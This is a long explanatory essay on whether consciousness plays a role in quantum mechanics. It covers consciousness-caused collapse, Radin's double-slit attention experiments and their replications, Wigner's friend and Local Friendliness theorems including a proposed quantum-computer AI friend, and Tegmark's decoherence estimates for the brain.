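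Under Tononi's theory, even very simple systems have some consciousness, which makes the model easier to test. One such system has two elements, A and B, which are each either on or off and swap states at every step. Because each depends on the other, the pair has Φ = 1. The state with A on and B off has a different Q-shape from the state with both off. A physicist could therefore put the pair into a superposition of these two states, which Chalmers and McQueen call Schrödinger's dyad, and look for interference. If she finds it, either the pair isn't conscious or consciousness doesn't cause rapid collapse.

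In 2016 physicists built something close to this, a quantum gate in a superposition of swapping its two inputs and not swapping them. The superposition survived. But information flowed through the gate in only one direction, and Tononi's theory requires the two elements to act on each other. Chalmers and McQueen suggest using trapped ions that exchange their states without any measurement in between.

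They expect such superpositions to survive too, and write that it would be "foolhardy to bet against" larger and larger ones. A supporter could then say that consciousness starts only above some higher value of Φ, that collapse is slow, or that Tononi's theory is wrong. Each precise version of the view can therefore be refuted, but supporters of the general idea can always say that collapse requires a more complicated system. The decisive experiment would look for interference in an isolated human being or, slightly more realistically, in a detailed simulation of a brain on a quantum computer. Interference between two conscious states in a person would refute the view, but if a simulation showed it, a supporter could still say that only living brains cause collapse.

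### Stapp's proposal about attention

The physicist Henry Stapp, the best-known recent defender of consciousness-caused collapse, used the Zeno effect to explain how the mind could influence the body. In his theory, the mind decides which question to put to the brain, and the answer is random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. A person can't choose the answer, but she can choose how often to ask. When she concentrates on raising her arm, her mind asks in rapid succession whether the brain is in the state that leads to that movement. After the first yes, the repeated questions hold the state in place long enough for the arm to go up. This influence would not violate the Born rule.

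Physicists have demonstrated the quantum Zeno effect with atoms. It can move a system as well as hold it still, if each measurement differs slightly from the last. De Barros and Oas describe a model in which Stapp treats part of the brain's activity as an oscillator, something like a pendulum. In this model, the swing grows in amplitude if the mind observes it in the right sequence, and stays the same if the mind doesn't observe it.

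The main objection comes from decoherence. A warm, wet brain interacts constantly with its surroundings. The Zeno effect works only if the questions come faster than the process they are meant to stop, so it fails if the surroundings disturb the brain's state many times between questions. Stapp replied that decoherence turns the brain's state into a mixture of nearly classical alternatives but doesn't select one of them, so the mind's questions can still act on them. He chose oscillator states that behave almost classically and survive decoherence well.

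The reply is right that the Zeno effect doesn't need superpositions of very different brain states, but a rough calculation shows that speed is still a problem. Let α be the amplitude of the swing, in units where α² is the average number of energy quanta in the oscillator. Suppose the mind tries to double the amplitude in N equal steps. The chance of a yes at each step is e^(−(α/N)²), so the chance of a yes every time is e^(−α²/N), which is close to 1 only if N is much larger than α². An oscillation of 40 cycles per second, typical of some brain rhythms, contains about 10¹¹ quanta at body temperature from random heat alone. The mind would therefore need to ask well over a hundred billion questions during one act of attention. De Barros and Oas regard the model's problems as surmountable, and Stapp could simply postulate that minds work this fast. But his theory treats the choice of questions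 as a basic process and has no equation for it, so it gives no reason to expect that rate.

### Can a mind affect a quantum event in the laboratory?

Some researchers have run experiments to look directly for an influence of the mind. These experiments are weaker tests of consciousness-caused collapse than they seem. Von Neumann proved that measurements on a system give the same statistics wherever collapse happens, so the ordinary version of the view predicts no effect. A negative result therefore would not count against that version, while a positive result would require the mind to have some further power.

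In 1977 Hall, Shimony and colleagues tried to use collapse to send a message. Two counters displayed the decays from one radioactive source. A person at the first counter either looked at it or didn't, and a person at the second tried to tell from his own counter whether the first person had looked. If a mind could sense whether somebody else had already made a result definite, the second person should have done better than chance, but he didn't. The experiment counts against the claim that people can feel a collapse, a claim Wigner never made.

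The most discussed studies come from Dean Radin at the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California, an organisation whose research includes psychic phenomena. *Consciousness and the Double-Slit Interference Pattern* (Radin, Michel and colleagues, 2012) reports the first series, in which each session consisted of 40 periods of 15 to 30 seconds. People directed their attention towards a double-slit apparatus in half of the periods and away from it in the other half. Radin predicted that attention would weaken the interference slightly. It did so over 250 sessions with 137 people, and the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference was about 6 in a million. Another 250 sessions with nobody present showed nothing unusual.

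The effect in this research is tiny, about 0.001% of the light's intensity in a later report. If that figure were a loss of visibility, the relation between visibility and path information would imply a record good enough to guess each photon's path correctly 50.2% of the time. Radin's hypothesis doesn't explain how attention would obtain even that much information. With an effect this small, drift in the equipment and choices in the analysis also matter a great deal.

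Walleczek and von Stillfried (2019), in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*, analysed a replication designed to deal with both. A foundation that had helped to pay for the original work, and of which Walleczek was a director, commissioned Radin himself to run it. He specified the analysis in advance and didn't know which data belonged to which condition until it was finished. There were 250 sessions with a participant and 250 without. Each session had 20 trials, and each trial consisted of two 30-second periods in which a computer told the participant to concentrate or to relax. That makes 10,000 trials, divided equally among eight conditions:

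| Instructions in the two periods | Prediction with a participant | Result with a participant | Result with nobody present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate, relax | Decrease | Not significant | Significant decrease (p = 0.021) |
| Relax, concentrate | Increase | Not significant | Not significant |
| Relax, relax | No difference | Not a test of the effect | Not significant |
| Concentrate, concentrate | No difference | Not a test of the effect | Not significant (p = 0.067) |

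Neither prediction came true. The only significant result in the predicted direction came from an empty room, where the instructions were just labels on stretches of time. The difference was about 0.016%, more than ten times the effect Radin had reported. Walleczek and von Stillfried concluded that the method has a built-in error that can look like an influence of the mind.

Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020), in a commentary on the paper, objected that with eight comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. After correcting for this, they found that none of the eight was significant. Walleczek and von Stillfried (2020), in *Response*, said that no correction was necessary because each comparison tested its own prediction. Radin and colleagues have the stronger argument. The chance that at least one of eight comparisons will produce a p-value of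 0.021 or lower by luck is about 16%, and it is about 4% even if we count only the two empty-room conditions that could imitate the predicted effect. The evidence for a built-in error is therefore modest. But the correction doesn't help Radin's hypothesis, because the sessions with participants showed no significant effect even without it.

Radin and colleagues also said that a test of the light's variability, rather than its average, gave a significant result. Walleczek and von Stillfried replied that Radin had added this test to the computer script years after the planned analysis was complete. If so, the result can't count as a success in this experiment, though it does suggest a hypothesis for a new one.

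Other attempts have followed the same course. Tremblay (2019), in *Independent re-analysis of alleged mind-matter interaction in double-slit experimental data*, re-analysed two years of Radin's data and found that the original method of discarding extreme values had made the results look more significant than they were. When these values were discarded properly, the shifts were in the predicted direction but not significant. Tremblay's own first test had a similar flaw, and a *Correction* (2021) replaced the figures and upheld the main conclusions. Radin and Delorme, in *Psychophysical Effects on an Interference Pattern in a Double-Slit Optical System*, then re-examined the data for changes in variance, in an analysis they called exploratory. In a 2019 replication by Gabriel Guerrer in São Paulo, the formal tests were not significant, and effects appeared only in analyses he made afterwards.

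Radin and colleagues count 28 experiments of this kind. Eleven had significant results, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. That would be impressive if all the researchers had fixed their analyses beforehand, but the count includes exploratory work. A researcher who can choose among several analyses will find a significant result much more often than 5% of the time.

The newest study follows the same pattern. Radin (2025), in *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference*, sent an optical apparatus to each of 47 people around the world, chosen for their skill at focusing attention. According to an online summary of the paper, each completed ten half-hour sessions. They saw feedback from one bright spot in the interference pattern while the apparatus recorded a second spot that nobody watched. The data did not support the three preregistered hypotheses overall, although one measure,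 the skew of the light readings, remained significant after correction. An exploratory analysis then found that interference declined steadily during observation (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁴), but not in 212 sessions without observers. The comparison with the unwatched spot improves the design. But light readings taken moments apart are not independent, which can make p-values far too small, and Radin did not predict this trend. A new experiment is needed to test for the trend alone, preferably in someone else's laboratory.

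A larger study, *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness* (Maier, Dechamps and Pflitsch, 2018), tested the simpler question of whether people can influence chance. In it, 12,571 people tried online to affect a random number generator driven by a quantum process. The results were about ten times more probable if intention has no effect than under the alternative hypothesis tested.

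## What is an observer in the other interpretations?

Wigner's friend is a useful test for the other interpretations too. The friend has looked for a flash, Wigner is waiting outside the sealed laboratory, and the Schrödinger equation gives a superposition of a friend who saw it and a friend who saw nothing. Supporters of any interpretation have to explain what, if anything, the friend's looking changed, and whether "the friend saw a flash" is simply true or true only in relation to someone or something.

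### Theories with no special observer

In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, also called pilot-wave theory, the wave function guides particles that always have definite positions, and it never collapses. The particles that make up the detector and the friend's brain end up in an arrangement that belongs either to "flash" or to "no flash". The other part of the wave function still exists, but it no longer affects how these particles move unless the two parts come back together.

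Results look random in this theory because nobody knows the exact starting positions. If the positions are initially spread as the Born rule requires, the equations keep them spread that way, so the theory matches the standard predictions. Allori and Bricmont add that measurements of anything other than position generally don't reveal a property that the system already had. The result of a spin measurement, for example, depends on how the apparatus is built as well as on the particle. So step 1 of the popular argument is partly right in this theory, but the apparatus affects the result whether or not anyone looks at it. The theory's drawback is that a particle's velocity can depend instantly on the positions of distant particles.

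Spontaneous-collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation instead. GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed the best-known version in 1986. In it, each particle becomes localised at random, on average about once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. A gram of matter contains about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, so one of them collapses roughly every 2 × 10⁻⁸ seconds. If the matter is a pointer in a superposition of two readings, its particles are entangled, so a single collapse settles the position of the whole pointer. The detector therefore has a definite reading before the friend looks at it. A brick in a superposition of two places would collapse just as quickly.

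### Many worlds and many minds

Hugh Everett modelled observers as machines with memories. When such a machine looks for the flash, its memory contains "flash" in one part of the resulting state and "no flash" in the other. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation call these parts branches once decoherence has separated them. An observer is any physical subsystem that has a record in each branch, so a camera branches just as a person does. "The friend saw a flash" is true in one branch and false in the other.

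In 1988 the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer considered a variant in which the physical state branches but each person has a single non-physical mind, which follows one branch at random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. One difficulty is that Wigner's mind could follow one branch and his friend's mind the other, leaving Wigner talking to a body that has no mind. Albert and Loewer preferred to give each person infinitely many minds, so that each branch has some of them, in the proportions the Born rule requires. Consciousness is essential to this view but does not affect the physical state, which always obeys the Schrödinger equation.

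### Relational quantum mechanics

In relational quantum mechanics, which the physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed in 1996, any physical system can be an observer, including a single atom. When two systems interact, a property of one takes a definite value relative to the other. The flash has therefore happened relative to the friend, but there is no fact about it yet relative to Wigner, who has not interacted with the laboratory.

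Speed works in a similar way. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and neither the train nor the track has to be aware of the passenger. Relational facts are stranger than speeds because no simple rule converts one system's facts into another's, but the interpretation still gives consciousness no role.

### QBism: a tool for agents

QBism, which Christopher Fuchs, Rüdiger Schack and others developed from an earlier "quantum Bayesianism", does need an observer who can think. This observer is an agent who acts on the world, has experiences and holds expectations about what she will experience next. In QBism, a quantum state records one agent's expectations. Collapse is her revision of those expectations after a new experience, and the Born rule is a standard for keeping her bets about future experiences consistent. Wigner and his friend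 assign different states because they have had different experiences, and neither is mistaken.

So far this is a claim about the theory's purpose. A weather forecast is also a tool for people with expectations, but that doesn't mean forecasters cause the weather.

QBists, however, go further and hold that a measurement is an action an agent takes on the world, and that its result is an experience that comes into being through that action. The agent doesn't control the result, even though this view sounds closer to the idea that minds make reality. If she assigns a 90% probability to a detector clicking, she should expect it not to click one time in ten, whatever she wants. QBists believe in a world outside the agent, partly because it responds unpredictably to her actions.

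Zwirn (2026), in *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, objects that QBists don't specify how an agent's experience creates a result. The objection is fair, but this gap in their account doesn't imply that the mind has any power over which result occurs.

Zwirn also objects to the simpler reply that Wigner's superposition only expresses his ignorance. If Wigner believes that his friend has already seen one definite result, he should use ordinary probabilities, which give different predictions for a joint measurement than a superposition does. Since 2018, physicists have proved theorems based on this tension.

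### Frauchiger and Renner's four agents

Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner, physicists in Zurich, published a thought experiment in 2018 with two friends in sealed laboratories and two people outside. Call the friends Anna and Ben, and the people outside their laboratories Wanda and Will. Anna tosses a quantum coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. After heads she sends Ben a particle with its spin down. After tails she sends one in an equal superposition of down and up. Ben measures whether the spin is down or up. For anyone outside, the state of the two laboratories is then

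(1/√3) × ([heads, down] + [tails, down] + [tails, up])

Wanda measures Anna's whole laboratory to find out whether it is in the superposition [heads] + [tails] or [heads] − [tails], instead of asking Anna how the coin landed. Will tests Ben's laboratory for [down] + [up] or [down] − [up]. Each test has two possible results, "plus" and "minus".

Frauchiger and Renner make three assumptions:

- Quantum theory applies to everything, including people who use it, at least when it predicts a result with certainty.
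- If one agent is certain that another, reasoning with the same theory, is certain of something, the first can be certain of it too.
- Each measurement has only one result.

Suppose that Wanda gets minus. She can reason that Ben saw "up", because the two parts of the state with "down" together contain Anna's laboratory in the plus state, which never gives minus. Since Ben saw "up", he can be certain that the coin landed tails, because the state has no part with heads and "up". Since Anna saw tails, she can be certain that Will's result will be plus, because she sent Ben a particle in the state [down] + [up]. By the second assumption, Wanda can also be certain that Will's result will be plus.

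But the amplitude for both to get minus is (1/√3) × 1/2 × (1 − 1 + 1) = 1/(2√3), so this happens in one run in twelve, and at least one assumption is therefore false.

Each inference is correct when tested, but the tests require different experiments. Checking what Ben saw after Wanda gets minus requires reading his record instead of letting Will make his measurement. Checking Anna's prediction about Will requires reading her record instead of letting Wanda make her measurement. This suggests the most common reply, that Wanda can't adopt Anna's certainty. Anna treats tails as the settled outcome, while Wanda needs the heads part of the state for her own prediction. QBists and relationalists have a principled reason to reject the second assumption, since they hold that certainties or facts belong to a particular agent or system.

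Supporters of many worlds reject the third assumption, while supporters of spontaneous collapse reject the first, because the coin toss in a real laboratory would already have collapsed the state. In pilot-wave theory the coin lands one way, but Wanda's measurement makes the other part of the wave function relevant again. Anna left that part out, so her prediction is unreliable.

### Local Friendliness

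As *Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality* explains, Frauchiger and Renner's argument depends on assumptions about quantum theory itself.<br>

Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, proved a theorem whose assumptions don't mention quantum theory at all. They call the three together Local Friendliness:

- Observed events are absolute. A result that someone observes is a single event, and it isn't relative to anyone or anything.
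- Choices are free. Experimenters can choose what to measure in a way that has no connection with relevant earlier events.
- Influences are local. A choice doesn't change the probability of an event that light from the choice could not reach in time.

The simplest version has one friend, Charlie, in a sealed laboratory, with Alice outside it and Bob far away. Charlie and Bob each receive one particle of an entangled pair, and Charlie measures his. Alice then either asks Charlie for his result and records it as her own, or reverses everything that has happened in the laboratory, including the changes in Charlie's memory, and measures his particle herself in a different way. Bob chooses between two measurements of his particle. Every measurement gives +1 or −1.

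After many runs, Alice and Bob multiply their results together in each run and average the products. Write E(ask, 1) for the average when Alice asks and Bob makes his first measurement, and so on. Local Friendliness implies that

E(ask, 1) + E(ask, 2) + E(rewind, 1) − E(rewind, 2) ≤ 2

To see why, take only the runs in which Charlie got +1. Let β₁ and β₂ be the averages of Bob's two measurements in those runs, and α the average of Alice's result when she rewinds. When Alice asks Charlie for his result, hers is +1, so the first two terms add up to β₁ + β₂. The average product of two quantities that are always +1 or −1 is at most 1 minus the gap between their averages, so the third term is at most 1 − |α − β₁| and the fourth contributes at most 1 − |α + β₂|. Together they contribute at most 2 − |β₁ + β₂|, so the total can't exceed 2. The same argument applies to the runs in which Charlie got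 −1.

The proof uses all three assumptions. If observed events are absolute, Charlie's result exists even in runs where Alice later erases it, so we can group those runs by his result. If choices are free, Charlie gets +1 equally often whether Alice asks or rewinds. If influences are local, Bob's averages don't depend on what Alice does, and hers don't depend on what he does.

Quantum mechanics predicts a larger total, up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Rewinding restores the entanglement between the two particles, and with the best choice of measurements each of the four terms contributes 1/√2. If Alice can really do this to an observer, at least one of the three assumptions is false.

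The inequality has the same form as one physicists use to test Bell's theorem, John Bell's 1964 proof that no local theory with results fixed in advance can match quantum mechanics. Many physicists respond to Bell by saying that a measurement nobody makes has no result, but that doesn't help here because Charlie makes his measurement in every run. When Alice and Bob each have three measurements to choose from, the two theorems set different limits, and results can break Bell's limits without breaking those of Local Friendliness.

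### A photon's path as a friend

Bong and colleagues also tested their inequalities with pairs of photons whose polarisations were entangled. An optical element sent each photon along one of two paths according to its polarisation, and the path served as the friend. To read the friend's result, the team inserted a mirror that revealed the path. To reverse the friend's measurement, they recombined the paths and then measured the polarisation directly. They collected about 91,000 pairs for each of nine combinations of settings.

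The team varied how much of the mixture was fully entangled. At 80% the results broke one of Bell's limits but none of the 932 limits from Local Friendliness. At 87% they broke a Local Friendliness limit too, as quantum mechanics predicts.

A photon's path is a poor substitute for the friend in the thought experiment, and Bong and colleagues call the experiment a proof of principle. The path has only two states, keeps no lasting record and leaves no trace in its surroundings, which is why the team could reverse the "observation" so easily. Anyone who thinks no observation took place can keep all three assumptions. Tim Maudlin commented that "nobody thinks a photon is an observer". Relationalists come close to thinking it is one, but they had already given up absolute facts. The experiment also left ordinary loopholes open, since the two sides were too close together to rule out signals between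 them and the detectors missed many photons.

*Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (Zeng, Labib and Russo, 2025) reported tests with larger friends made of qubits, the two-state units of a quantum computer. It measured a friend's size by its "branch factor", the number of basic operations needed to make its two record states interfere minus the number needed to tell them apart. A friend of 17 qubits, which are all 0 after one result and all 1 after the other, has a branch factor of 17 − 1 = 16. A single photon's path has a branch factor of 0. The 17-qubit friend broke the limit on a Quantinuum machine, while the largest friend to break it on an IBM machine had a branch factor of 4.

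Seventeen copies of one bit are a more robust record than a photon's path, but they still barely qualify as an observer. Nobody knows the branch factor of a human eye or brain. Zeng and colleagues also did not separate Alice and Charlie from Bob. The review *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (October 2026) says that conclusive tests with genuine observers are still far beyond experimental reach and may never be feasible.

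### A friend who can think

In *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022) propose a friend that would be harder to dismiss, a human-level artificial intelligence called QUALL-E that runs on a quantum computer. It would read one qubit, think about the value and send Alice a message. She would either read the message or return it unread and run the computer backwards.

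Their theorem replaces "observed events are absolute" with three assumptions about thoughts, and adds two about technology. The six can't all be true. Wiseman and colleagues match each one to an approach that rejects it:

| Assumption | Approach that rejects it |
|---|---|
| A free choice has no connection with events outside its future reach at light speed | Pilot-wave theory |
| Every thought depends on physical events in the thinker's brain or processor | The single-mind version of many worlds |
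| My communicable thoughts are real without qualification | Many worlds, relational quantum mechanics and QBism |
| If a system displays intelligence at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine | Spontaneous-collapse theories |
| A digital computer can have human-level intelligence | Roger Penrose's theory of collapse and mind |
| Large, fast quantum computers are possible | Chalmers and McQueen's model of consciousness-caused collapse |

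The experiment could still work if spontaneous collapse theories are right, because the collapses are rare, random and local, and a quantum computer could correct them like any other error. QUALL-E would stay in a superposition, and nothing in the physical state would single out one of its thoughts as the real one.

The experiment would be enormously difficult. Wiseman and colleagues guess that human-level intelligence needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and from this they estimate that QUALL-E would need some 3 × 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits. With the error correction they first consider, QUALL-E would take almost 600 years to complete one second of human-level thought, though they discuss ways to speed this up. If QUALL-E thought at human speed, Bob would have to be about a light-second away, nearly as far as the Moon. QUALL-E would also have to consent, since rewinding would erase a second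 or so of its experience, if it has any.

If the results broke the limit and other laboratories repeated them, at least one of the four assumptions that aren't about technology would be false, but the experiment would not show which. If the results stayed within the limit on a computer that otherwise worked, physicists would have reason to suspect that quantum mechanics fails somewhere between a few qubits and a thinking machine. They would need to find out whether the failure depends on mass, complexity, intelligence or something else before attributing it to consciousness.

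The physicist Kent (2023) argues in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* that the theorem needs a further assumption, because the number of thinking agents could differ between phases of the experiment. He also doubts that human-level performance is enough to make the assumptions about thoughts plausible, and suggests that these assumptions require consciousness. Wiseman and colleagues had avoided that word to keep the theorem out of disputes about what consciousness is. Kent's point seems right for readers who care about a friend's report only because they believe the friend experienced something. They could reject the experiment by denying that QUALL-E is conscious.

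Okon (2022), in *Reassessing the strength of a class of Wigner's friend no-go theorems*, is more sceptical and concludes that the original Local Friendliness theorem fails to place significant constraints on physical reality. This seems too strong as a judgement of the theorem's logic, since its three assumptions do imply the inequality. His conclusion is easier to defend on the present evidence, because no one has reversed a measurement made by anything that most people would call an observer.

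Other physicists have found that the conflict doesn't depend on one special arrangement. *Extended Wigner's friend paradoxes do not require nonlocal correlations* (2023) gives a version of the Frauchiger–Renner argument without correlations that violate Bell's limits. It relies instead on contextuality, which means, roughly, that no one can assign every quantity a value that doesn't depend on what else is measured with it. *Connecting extended Wigner's friend arguments and noncontextuality* (2024) uses the same idea to derive new Local Friendliness inequalities, and *An extended Wigner's friend no-go theorem inspired by generalized contextuality* (2025) adds a theorem called Noncontextual Friendliness.

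### Relative facts and the power of minds

These theorems challenge but don't refute the idea that every observed result is a fact for everyone. Pilot-wave theory keeps such facts by allowing faster-than-light influences. A theory in which the quantum states of large objects collapse can keep them by making it impossible to reverse a real observer's measurement.

Zwirn argues that anyone who denies absolute facts must also explain what it means for two people to compare results, and he thinks that many accounts implicitly reintroduce absolute facts at this point. His own proposal, Convivial Solipsism, bases scientific objectivity on coherence within each observer's perspective.

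None of this implies that consciousness acts on matter. In the proof of the inequality, Charlie's result is a number that either exists or doesn't, and the proof doesn't depend on his mind having produced it. The thoughtful version uses thoughts to decide whose results count as facts, but doesn't treat them as a cause of anything. If facts are relative, they may be relative to an atom or a branch as easily as to a person.

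A total near 2.83 with a conscious friend would count against the view that consciousness causes collapse, because Alice could not restore the entanglement if Charlie's awareness had collapsed the state.

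## Can quantum states last long enough in a brain to matter?

Step 4 of the popular argument includes the claim that consciousness is itself a quantum process. This could be true even if steps 2 and 3 are false. The main difficulty is that neural events take roughly a thousandth to a tenth of a second, and most superpositions in warm, wet tissue should lose their interference long before that.

### Which quantum effects are in dispute

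Every brain is quantum mechanical in one sense, as is all other matter. Quantum mechanics determines which atoms bond, how proteins fold and which ions fit through a channel in a cell membrane. Neuroscientists rely on this chemistry without having to write down a quantum state for a neuron.

Quantum chance can also affect the nervous system. A light-sensitive cell in the retina can respond to a single photon, and whether it absorbs a particular photon is random. But any other source of random noise would have the same effect on the cell, so the response doesn't require a superposition to survive inside it.

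The disputed claim is that superposition or entanglement lasts long enough in the brain to change what neurons do in a way that ordinary chemistry plus random noise could not. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, distinguish this from the stronger claim that such states help to determine or realise experience. The stronger claim depends on the weaker one.

### What birds and leaves can show

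Bird navigation is probably the best case for a working quantum effect in an animal. European robins use the Earth's magnetic field as a compass, and very weak radio-frequency fields can disorient them. In the leading explanation, blue light strikes a protein in the retina called cryptochrome and moves an electron from one part of the protein to another. This leaves two unpaired electrons with entangled spins. (Spin is a built-in property that makes a particle act like a tiny magnet.) The pair alternates between two joint spin states that lead to different chemical products, and the direction of the Earth's field affects how much of each product forms.

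The Earth's magnetic field gives an electron several million times less energy than random thermal motion does, but the mechanism can still work because thermal motion hardly affects spins. An electron's spin turns about 1.4 million times a second in the Earth's field, so the pair has to stay coherent for around a microsecond. Nobody has yet shown that cryptochrome is the sensor in a living bird. Robin cryptochrome does respond to magnetism in the test tube, but the fields in those experiments were much stronger than the Earth's.

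Photosynthesis was once the more famous example. In 2007 Gregory Engel and colleagues found oscillating signals in a bacterial light-harvesting protein cooled to 77 kelvin. The signals lasted at least 660 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and the team took them as a sign that energy moves through the protein like a wave, taking several routes at once. Later measurements found that the relevant superpositions last only about 60 femtoseconds at room temperature. A 2020 review by Jianshu Cao and colleagues concluded that these superpositions are too brief to help move energy, and that the longer oscillations came from vibrating molecules.

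Some reviews, including *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez, 2026), still list photosynthesis next to bird navigation. That review correctly adds that neither case establishes anything similar in neural tissue. If the explanation of the birds' compass is right, it shows that a useful quantum effect can occur in warm, wet conditions. But the compass depends on spins, which interact weakly with their surroundings and have to stay coherent for a microsecond. Most proposals about the brain involve the positions of ions or proteins, which affect their surroundings much more strongly.

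### Tegmark's calculation

The physicist Max Tegmark made the best-known estimate of how long such superpositions could last. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), he worked out roughly how quickly the surroundings would destroy a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing.

When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane. Tegmark calculated that about a million ions enter, based on the change in voltage, about 0.1 volts, and the area of bare membrane on a nerve fibre 10 centimetres long. In a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these ions would be both inside and outside the cell, in positions about 10 nanometres apart.

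Water molecules and other ions constantly collide with the ions at a neuron's membrane. At body temperature, the wavelength of these particles is about 0.03 nanometres, far less than the 10 nanometres between the two sides of the membrane, so a single collision is enough to record which side an ion is on. A lone ion would keep its superposition for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, a collision with any one of them records the neuron's state, so the superposition would last only a millionth as long, about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

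Ions also pull on one another from a distance. For this effect Tegmark derived the estimate

decoherence time ≈ a³√(mkT) / (Ngq²s)

Here a is the distance to the nearest outside ion, m is that ion's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. N is the number of charges in the superposition, g is Coulomb's constant, q is the charge of one ion and s is the distance between the two positions. For a firing neuron, the result is about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

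Tegmark applied the same formula to microtubules, hollow protein tubes that form part of the skeleton of cells. Some physicists had suggested that a kink in the tube's electrical polarisation could travel along it. He assumed that the kink had a charge of about 1,000 electrons and was in a superposition of two positions at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a tube. The superposition would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The kink would take about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross even a short tube, five million times as long.

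These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Tegmark tried to err toward longer times. Firing takes about 10⁻³ seconds, so the estimate for neurons would have to be wrong by a factor of at least 10¹⁶ for interference between firing and not firing to play any part. This rules out a quantum computer whose basic units are firing neurons. It doesn't count against Stapp's theory of attention, which never needed such interference, as he pointed out in a reply with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000).

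### The reply about microtubules

The microtubule figure was more controversial. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, and Roger Penrose had proposed that consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but objected that Tegmark had analysed the wrong kind of superposition in microtubules. The Penrose–Hameroff theory involves a superposition of two slightly different shapes of tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules.

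They kept the general form of Tegmark's formula and changed what went into it:

| Input | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in a superposition | The position of a travelling kink | The shape of tubulin proteins |
| Distance between the two states | At least 24 nanometres | About 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the size of an atomic nucleus |
| Electrical effect on nearby ions | That of a net charge of about 1,000 electrons | That of a dipole (separated positive and negative charge) |
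| Weakening of electric forces by the surroundings | None | Tenfold |
| Decoherence time | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

They also suggested that a gel of the protein actin could surround bundles of microtubules, order the nearby water and keep stray ions away. Quantum states would then last longer, between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds, which is long enough for neural events.

Later reviews sometimes misreport the figures in this exchange. Ma and Wang give Tegmark's separation as 10⁻¹⁸ metres and the revised time as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, neither of which matches the original papers. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues, 2025) gives the revised range as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴⁰ seconds, which is evidently a misprint.

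Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark should have tested the theory its supporters hold. But most of the increase in their estimated decoherence time comes from using a shorter distance, s. The time is inversely proportional to s, so reducing s from 24 nanometres to 10⁻¹⁵ metres makes it 24 million times longer. Atoms in a warm protein move by about 10⁻¹¹ metres, ten thousand times the proposed displacement. Two shapes that differ by so little are almost the same state. They affect nearby ions almost identically, which is why the superposition lasts, but this also makes it hard to see how the rest of the neuron could respond differently to them.

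A superposition should also decay faster when more proteins share it. Hagan and colleagues calculate that about 10⁹ tubulins would have to share a superposition for it to collapse within half a second, as the theory requires. Each tubulin has its own neighbouring ions, which can record its shape. In the type of decay that Tegmark's formula describes, 10⁹ independent sets of neighbours destroy the interference about 30,000 times (√10⁹) faster than one set. By this rough calculation, a superposition that would last 10⁻⁴ seconds with one set would last about 3 × 10⁻⁹ seconds.

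Tegmark also assumes in his derivation that nearby ions barely move before the interference disappears. Hagan and colleagues note that this assumption fails over times as long as the one they calculate, and they count this against Tegmark. But their own figure depends on the same derivation, so the problem affects it at least as much. In 10⁻⁵ seconds an ion in water drifts a few hundred nanometres, so many different ions would pass each protein.

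They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, whereas experience with quantum devices suggests the opposite. *Quantum Models of Mind* replies that this criticism considers the wrong temperature range. The formula describes ions moving freely in warm liquid, so its behaviour near absolute zero, where the liquid would be frozen, is weak evidence about whether it works at 37 °C.

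Finally, Hagan and colleagues compared the cell to a laser, which stays coherent at room temperature because it has a constant supply of energy. The comparison isn't very helpful. The energy keeps the laser's light waves in step, but laser light behaves much like a classical wave, so its coherence doesn't show that energy from the cell could preserve a superposition of two protein shapes.

### Would surroundings with a memory help?

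A more recent challenge concerns the forces from the surroundings, which don't change completely from one instant to the next. The time for which they stay correlated is called the memory time. Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, argues that Tegmark assumed a memory time of zero, and that a longer one slows decoherence. The proposed formula is

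decoherence time = √(Tegmark's time × memory time)

The square-root formula is an approximation for memory times much longer than Tegmark's time, so it can't be used as the memory time shrinks to zero. The square root also goes to zero in that limit, so the formula doesn't become Tegmark's result, contrary to what Dewan states. The more general equation in the same paper does have a sensible limit, in which interference fades exponentially at a rate set by Tegmark's time.

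Even where the formula applies, it doesn't help much. If the decoherence time starts at 10⁻¹³ seconds, surroundings with a memory time of 10⁻⁹ seconds extend it to only 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Extending it to a millisecond would require a memory time of 10⁷ seconds, nearly four months. Dewan puts the memory time of the fluid in neurons at 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds and agrees that Tegmark's conclusion about neurons stands.

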